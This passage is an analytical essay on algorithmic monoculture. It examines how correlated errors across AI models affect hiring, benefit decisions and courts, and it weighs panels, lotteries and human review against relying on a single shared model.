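| Both firms buy the program | 85% | – | 42.5% |

Each firm gains by buying the program whatever its rival does, so both buy it, and both end up less likely to get the star than before. When the first firm misses her, a second firm with its own ranking finds her 70 percent of the time. If both use the program, the second firm has to take the runner-up from the same list, who is the star only half the time.

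Courts do not compete for the same applicants, so this problem would not affect them in the same way. But for courts too, a new, less accurate opinion can be more useful than a repeat of a more accurate one.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A government that bought models from several companies might still find that they make many of the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance. In a set of 349, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and designs differed.

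They also had models rank real résumés for simulated firms, each of which interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of them may have been unsuited to the job, so not every rejection was necessarily a mistake.

When Kim and colleagues had a model grade other models' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. Appealing one model's judgment to another company's model could fail for the same reason.

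*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a legal test of 15 models. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. Shared errors are not the only possible reason the vote did worse than the best model. Three independent judges who are right 90, 60 and 60 percent of the time would reach the right majority only 79 percent of the time, because the two weaker judges often outvote the strong one.

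*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.77 on average. By the variance formula, averaging three models with that correlation leaves 85 percent of the error variance of a single model. The paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, and averaging three people at 0.2 would leave 47 percent. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from earlier work. Some correlation is also unavoidable in forecasting, since everyone tends to get surprising events wrong.

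None of these tests concerned right and wrong, where there is no answer key, but *Agreement Is Not Alignment* offers a hint about moral judgment. Its three models each departed from the majority of human annotators in 11 to 12 percent of cases. If those departures had been unrelated, any two models would have agreed with each other on at most about 80 percent of cases. They agreed with each other more often than with the annotators, so they must often have departed from the majority in the same cases. These figures don't show whether the models or the annotators were mistaken in those cases.

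### What speaks for a single judge

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, defend the shared algorithm against most of these complaints, although Raghavan helped start the debate. They point out that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be unemployed whether or not the firms share an algorithm, and that using separate algorithms only changes who those ten are. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds, in a model of a hiring market, that monoculture does not seem to seriously threaten overall welfare.

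This reply works for jobs because their number is fixed. A court that decides asylum claims or criminal charges has no fixed number of favourable verdicts, so one judge's mistake about an applicant does not open a place for someone else. Hedden and Raghavan accept that monoculture can exclude more people where nothing limits how often one person can win. Their example is film awards, which could all go to one actor, and they leave criminal justice to future work. Litigants also cannot go elsewhere, as firms in a market can.

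Their other replies carry over to courts better. Human judges also share errors, as when hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. The fair comparison is therefore with real judges, whose errors are partly correlated. But human prejudice varies between firms. Bommasani and colleagues cite a finding that 21 percent of firms accounted for 46 percent of racial bias in interview decisions, so an applicant could escape some of that bias by applying to other firms.

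A single judge's errors are also easier to find. An auditor could test one machine for prejudice against foreign surnames by running 1,000 files through it twice, changing only the surname. Testing 100 human judges the same way would take 200,000 readings, and many of the judges would notice the repeated files. If the auditor found a prejudice in the machine, its supplier could correct it for everyone at once, though a careless correction would also affect everyone. Retraining 100 judges would take much longer. The strongest argument for a single judge is that its errors are easier to find and correct, provided that somebody looks for them and has the power to correct them.

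Disagreement between judges helps people find errors. When two American federal appeals courts read a law differently, the Supreme Court often takes up the question. The New York bail study also depended on differences between lenient and strict judges, so it would have been impossible if one machine had made every decision.

Hedden and Raghavan consider a version of this the best objection to monoculture. In their simulations, people choose repeatedly between two options, taking whichever has done better so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, people who share all their information may abandon it for good. Groups that don't share information with each other identify the better option more often, because a run of bad luck in one group does not affect the others. Similarly, a machine that learned from results might stop releasing a certain kind of defendant if the first few it released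 missed court, and it would then get no evidence that most would have returned. Hedden and Raghavan add that a little randomness, or some variety among the people who choose, often prevents this kind of error.

The last reply is that scattered errors are no fairer to their victims than repeated ones. An applicant whom Judge Smith wrongly refuses is no better off because Judge Jones would have wronged somebody else. This is right for people who meet the system once, and for them the number of victims is what matters.

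However, many people deal with the same system repeatedly. Suppose a city's tenants must renew their housing benefit every year, and one deserving claim in ten is refused by mistake. If the mistakes fall at random, a deserving tenant can expect one wrongful refusal in ten years, and about 35 percent of these tenants will have none. If a machine refuses the same tenth every year, those tenants lose their benefit for all ten years and the others never lose it. The total loss is the same, but a family that could survive one year without the benefit may not survive ten. Creel and Hellman conclude that if errors remain, distributing them is better than concentrating them.

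### Panels, lotteries and second looks

A panel of different models can be as consistent as a single judge, because if the same panel votes on every case, it always treats identical files alike. Hedden and Raghavan, who call such a combination an ensemble, simulated firms choosing among 1,000 candidates from imperfect estimates of their quality. The firms hired best when they all used the average of their estimates, slightly worse when each used its own, and worst when they all used one estimate. They also argue that averaging can discourage people from gaming the system, since pleasing one member of the ensemble raises the overall score only a little.

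Each member of a panel adds to its cost, and the members have to differ enough to justify the expense. Given the figures for shared errors, a panel of leading language models may be only slightly better than one of them.

Drawing a new panel for each case reintroduces noise, though less than drawing a new single judge does. If the nine judges in the earlier example come from a large pool and all cases are equally hard, two panels will give opposite verdicts about 18 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for two single judges.

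Creel and Hellman recommend keeping a set of good programs and choosing one at random for each decision. Suppose ten of 1,000 applicants are qualified. One program finds all of them except Juan, and another finds all except Alice. The programs are equally accurate, but if every employer uses the first, Juan will never get an interview. Choosing at random gives both Alice and Juan a chance at each firm.

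In a benefits office, picking a model at random for each claim would be a poor method. Suppose ten models each wrongly refuse a different tenth of the deserving tenants. Random choice gives every deserving tenant a 10 percent risk of refusal each year, and two identical deserving claims get opposite verdicts 18 percent of the time. A vote of the ten models would accept all the deserving claims, because only one model opposes each. Random choice does better than the vote only for people whom most of the models misjudge. A tenant whom seven of the ten wrongly refuse always loses the vote, but has a 30 percent chance of being accepted by a randomly chosen model.

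The philosopher John Broome argues that when people have equal claims to something that cannot be divided, fairness requires giving them equal chances. He thinks people with slightly weaker claims should still get some chance, which would support a weighted lottery. Hedden and Raghavan find this far from obvious, and think fairness may simply favour whoever has the strongest claim. Broome's argument also covers only scarce goods, such as the last place in the addiction programme, and asylum is not scarce in that way. Adding randomness to asylum verdicts would bring back the lottery between judges that the machine was meant to end.

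It would be better to put every case through the same process but have a different kind of judge do the review. The city could have a person, rather than another copy of the model, review every refusal. Similar cases would then get different outcomes only where their reviewers judge differently. This costs more than a lottery and brings back some human noise, but it gives people who were wrongly refused a real second chance.

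Randomness is also useful for choosing which cases to check. If the city's model decides 10,000 claims a year and officials independently decide a random 200 of them, the inconsistency affects at most 2 percent of claims. Suppose the model and the officials each get one in ten yes-or-no claims wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 36 of the 200 claims, and the model will be wrong on about 18 of those. Its mistakes are likely to resemble one another, which would help the city notice them.

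### Courts that share one tool

Several court systems have begun to give their judges the same AI tool. Israel has one of the broadest such plans. *השופטים יקבלו כלי חדש שיסייע לעבודתם. הוא יפחית את העומס?*, a report in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, describes a chat program built on Google's Gemini. After a trial with 1,000 judges and legal assistants, 1,650 are to use it in every case. It summarises pleadings and testimony and compares expert opinions, using only the documents in the file. Court officials say it will not replace judges' discretion. One judge who likes it says he has to check its work because it makes mistakes.

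American courts have adopted AI less uniformly. The Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* (2026) reports that half a dozen civil judges in Los Angeles are testing Learned Hand, a program that drafts tentative rulings, which the judges must review and edit. The program's maker says that courts in ten states use it, and the Michigan Supreme Court uses it to review applications for permission to appeal. Wu's *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings* reports that, of 112 federal judges surveyed, over 60 percent had used an AI tool in their judicial work and about 22 percent used one daily or weekly.

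Other governments are at an earlier stage. India is pilot testing an AI research assistant for judges, according to *AI Tool for Judges Undergoes Pilot Tests* (2026). In June, Britain announced AI assistants for the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes, according to Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week* (2026).

In all these accounts a human judge still gives the verdict, but a shared assistant can make judges' errors more alike. If a program leaves the same kind of fact out of every summary, every judge who relies on the summaries will miss it. Suppose, using invented figures, that the errors of three appeal judges correlate at 0.2 when they read the file themselves and at 0.6 when they all read one program's summary. The variance of their average error then rises from 0.47σ² to 0.73σ², where σ² is the variance of each judge's error.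 The Los Angeles district attorney, Nathan Hochman, has a related worry, that a judge who sees a draft ruling before forming a view will lean towards it.

The danger is greatest when a trial court and the court above it use the same program. The appeal judges may read a summary with the same gap that misled the trial judge. A court system could reduce this risk with little extra work by having appeal judges read the original documents on any disputed point before the summary.
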